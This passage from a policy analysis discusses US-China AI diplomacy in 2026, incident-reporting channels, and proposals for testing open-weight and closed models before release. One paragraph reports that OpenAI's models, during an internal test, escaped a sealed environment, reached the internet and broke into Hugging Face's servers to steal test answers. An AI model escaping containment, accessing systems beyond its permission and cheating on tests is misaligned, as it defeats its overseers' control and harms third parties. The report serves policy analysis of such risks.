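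The Chinese side had a somewhat different agenda. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the state broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian, listed three subjects for the November talks: common grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. Open weights were not on this list either, although the first could lead to them if the two sides agreed on which abilities count as a major risk.

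Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence as one of several areas for cooperation. They agreed to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions neither open weights nor any result from the AI dialogue.

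Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported. The two remarks are compatible, since rules between two countries aren't global. But no such agreement appears in the Chinese account, and Trump may have meant only the talks already planned.

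| 2026 | What the two governments did about AI | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Agreed to hold further talks | Misuse of open-source tools reportedly on the agenda |
| September, Washington | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Not in either government's passage on AI |
| November, Shenzhen | Xi called for coordination on risks, and Trump for cooperation | Not in the Chinese account |

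APEC itself could not have imposed a limit, because its members' commitments are voluntary. Before the summit, Chen Xu, the chair of APEC's senior officials, announced an "important consensus" focused on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reported that the leaders also adopted a statement on using digital technology to create jobs and prosperity.

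### What an incident channel can do

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree on which events they must report, how quickly they must report them, what information they must share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

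Bessent expects each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is feasible for closed models, because their developers can see how people use them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a July incident that would presumably qualify. During an internal test, OpenAI's models reportedly escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. This was apparently the breach that Hugging Face's staff investigated with GLM-5.2. OpenAI had its own records of what the models did, so the American government could have passed on a warning.

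If someone in a third country had instead run a copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had no records, and the Chinese government would have had nothing to report until a victim came forward. Even then, a warning could not stop other people from using their copies.

The channel could still help in the first hours after a release. Hugging Face is subject to American law and ModelScope to Chinese law, so if testers found an unexpected danger in a new model, the two governments could ask both sites to take it down at once. Well-prepared groups would already have it, but many opportunistic attackers would not. The September announcements do not provide for such requests.

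### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also made promises to other countries that could make a limit harder to accept. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members. Xi promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the organisation, which Chatham House describes as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI norms. When the commerce ministry proposed its October controls, it promised extra help with exports to the organisation's members, so they can expect easier access to Chinese models.

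China could keep that promise without open weights by offering members hosted access to a restricted model, but after the shutdown of Fable 5 many governments would be wary of depending on another state's servers.

China could also give each government a private copy of the weights, but these copies could leak. If 29 governments each held a copy, and each copy had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.98²⁹, or 44%. With a 5% chance per copy, it would be 77%. A limit on publication would not last long if dozens of governments held the weights, unless all of them protected their copies much better than this.

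If China used the organisation to compensate its partners, for example with cheap hosted access or computing power, they might be more willing to accept a limit that deprived them of new open models. But the United States is unlikely to adopt standards written by a body meant to reduce American influence. For now, the promise of access mostly gives Beijing another reason to ask for major concessions in return for restraint.

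### Shared norms for open weights

Loke and Casper think open weights are a good place for the two countries to start, mainly because anyone can check a published model. If the two countries agreed that open models must meet some standard, researchers in either one could download a model and test it without having to trust its developer or inspect a data centre.

Loke and Casper also argue that both governments want open models to succeed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China has built them into its industrial strategy. A serious accident, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment", could turn the public in both countries against open models, so each government has an interest in preventing one, even one caused by the other country's developers.

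Both countries had already started looking for such risks. China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more carefully, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other dangers. In the United States, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour.

Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts from the two countries, which would meet regularly, consult developers and compare concerns. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models, and might later agree on "red lines", abilities or risks that no model, open or closed, should have. They do not specify what the standards would contain or what would happen to a model that failed them.

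Published weights have the advantage of being easy to check, but researchers can test them only after everyone else can download them too, so they would discover a violation when nobody could reverse it. Testing before publication would require the developer to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, which requires some of the trust that Loke and Casper hope to do without. Researchers also can't tell from published weights whether the developer ran any tests before release.

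Checks after release can still support an agreement, because neither side could hide a breach for long. If a Chinese developer published a model above an agreed red line, American testers would probably know within weeks, and Washington could suspend its own commitments. A government that wanted the agreement to last would therefore have a reason to restrain its developers, though a weak one if it expected to gain more from one very popular release than from the agreement.

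Loke and Casper concede that each side may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies. China would have reason to suspect American testers of this, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips. Joint tests on agreed tasks would reduce the suspicion, though the tasks could teach each side something about attacking computer systems.

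They also warned that separate national rules would become harder to align over time. Since then, the White House has left open weights out of its review, while China has proposed licences for large models with automatic approval for open releases. The two governments now disagree on whether the state should control the publication of weights at all.

### Testing every capable model

In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called for compulsory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, closed as well as open. The tests would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological attacks, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He wrote that whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

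He thinks the idea is close to a consensus in the United States. He cites the Trump administration's moves towards testing and recent industry proposals that would cover the most capable models from any country and exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. He says the tests would work only if China took part, which he considers possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

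In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 24 November 2026), Gilad Abiri similarly suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go beyond Bessent's exchange of testing practices because developers would have duties.

| | Loke and Casper | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | High-risk open-weight models at first | All sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
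| What testers would check | Standards that the two countries have yet to write | Cyber, biological and alignment risks |
| Who would test | Researchers anywhere could check published weights | Not specified |
| After a failed test | Not specified | Not specified |
| Why a state might comply | An accident would threaten the open models it values | It also fears biological weapons made with AI |

The British and American institutes have already assessed one foreign open model, K3, before its weights were published, probably through Moonshot's hosted service. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights were released. An agreement could require a fixed interval, say 30 days, between the start of hosted access and publication of the weights. Each country could then test the other's models without entering its laboratories, and anyone could check that the developer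 had waited. But testers using a hosted service can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could after release, so they might underestimate the danger.

The hardest point to negotiate would be what a developer must do after its model fails a test. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and try again, as Anthropic did within three weeks in June. Safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model, sell only hosted access, or keep the model private. The same test would therefore burden Moonshot more than Anthropic. Chinese officials would notice that the proposal comes from the head of a company that sells closed models, and might regard it as a disguised ban on open weights.

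Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one possible way around this. Modular training aims to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. If the method works on frontier models, a developer could remove that part from an open model that failed a biology test, and the model could pass on the second attempt. The method would also have to make it hard for attackers to train the knowledge back in.

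The United States would also need a way to block the release of a model that failed a test. China could refuse to approve an export, but the American review is voluntary and does not let officials stop a company from publishing weights. To promise China that a dangerous American model would stay private, the US government would need a new law or export rule that survived a free-speech challenge.

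### Is a narrow agreement within reach?

Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) say terrorists using AI could endanger either the US or China, so both governments have reason to fear its misuse by others. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the two governments would find it very difficult to take "aggressive action together", because both value AI as a means of competing. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Trump said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

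Agreement looks most plausible in biology. A developer loses few customers if its open model can't help anyone make a virus, so China could accept a rule requiring this and keep nearly all the influence and industrial benefits it gets from open release. The United States could accept the same rule without weakening its lead in closed models. Biologists would lose some help with legitimate research, though vetted access to closed models could partly replace that help.

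Hacking ability is much harder to separate from the skills customers pay for. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can often find ways to attack it, and programming is one of the main uses of models like K3. A strict cyber test would therefore restrict the release of the models that win Chinese developers users abroad. Both governments also employ hackers and may not want to share what they know about what the best tools can do.

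Testing need not change who is ahead. If the release of every capable model were delayed 30 days for testing, an open model that would have trailed the closed frontier by 64 days would still trail it by 64 days. The United States would usually face the delay first, because its closed models reach each new level of capability first. If it shared its test results with China, Chinese officials could learn what their own developers' open models might be able to do in some months' time, and could prepare. That would be useful even without a binding rule, though American officials might hesitate to tell a rival exactly how strong their best models are.

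Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people on both sides and judged the prospects better than a few months earlier. One of those people, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, thought California could act first if the federal government moved slowly. Many of the largest American developers are based there, so a state testing law could cover them, but it would give China no assurance about developers in other states.

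There are also good reasons to think a narrow agreement would not limit the release of open-weight models. The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to report incidents, neither of which requires a developer to delay a release. The misuse of open-source tools, the one subject close to open weights, reportedly came up in May but was absent from the September announcements. Each government also has domestic reasons to avoid the subject of release. Washington wants the world to adopt American open models, and Beijing has promised automatic approval to its developers and access to its partners.

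Because an agreement on biology would be narrow, it would be easier to reach but would probably leave most releases unchanged. Developers could still publish a model as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro, as long as it did not help with viruses. If an attack with an open model later made both governments want a stricter rule, a working channel and shared tests would save them some months of negotiation, but the model used in the attack would still be in circulation.
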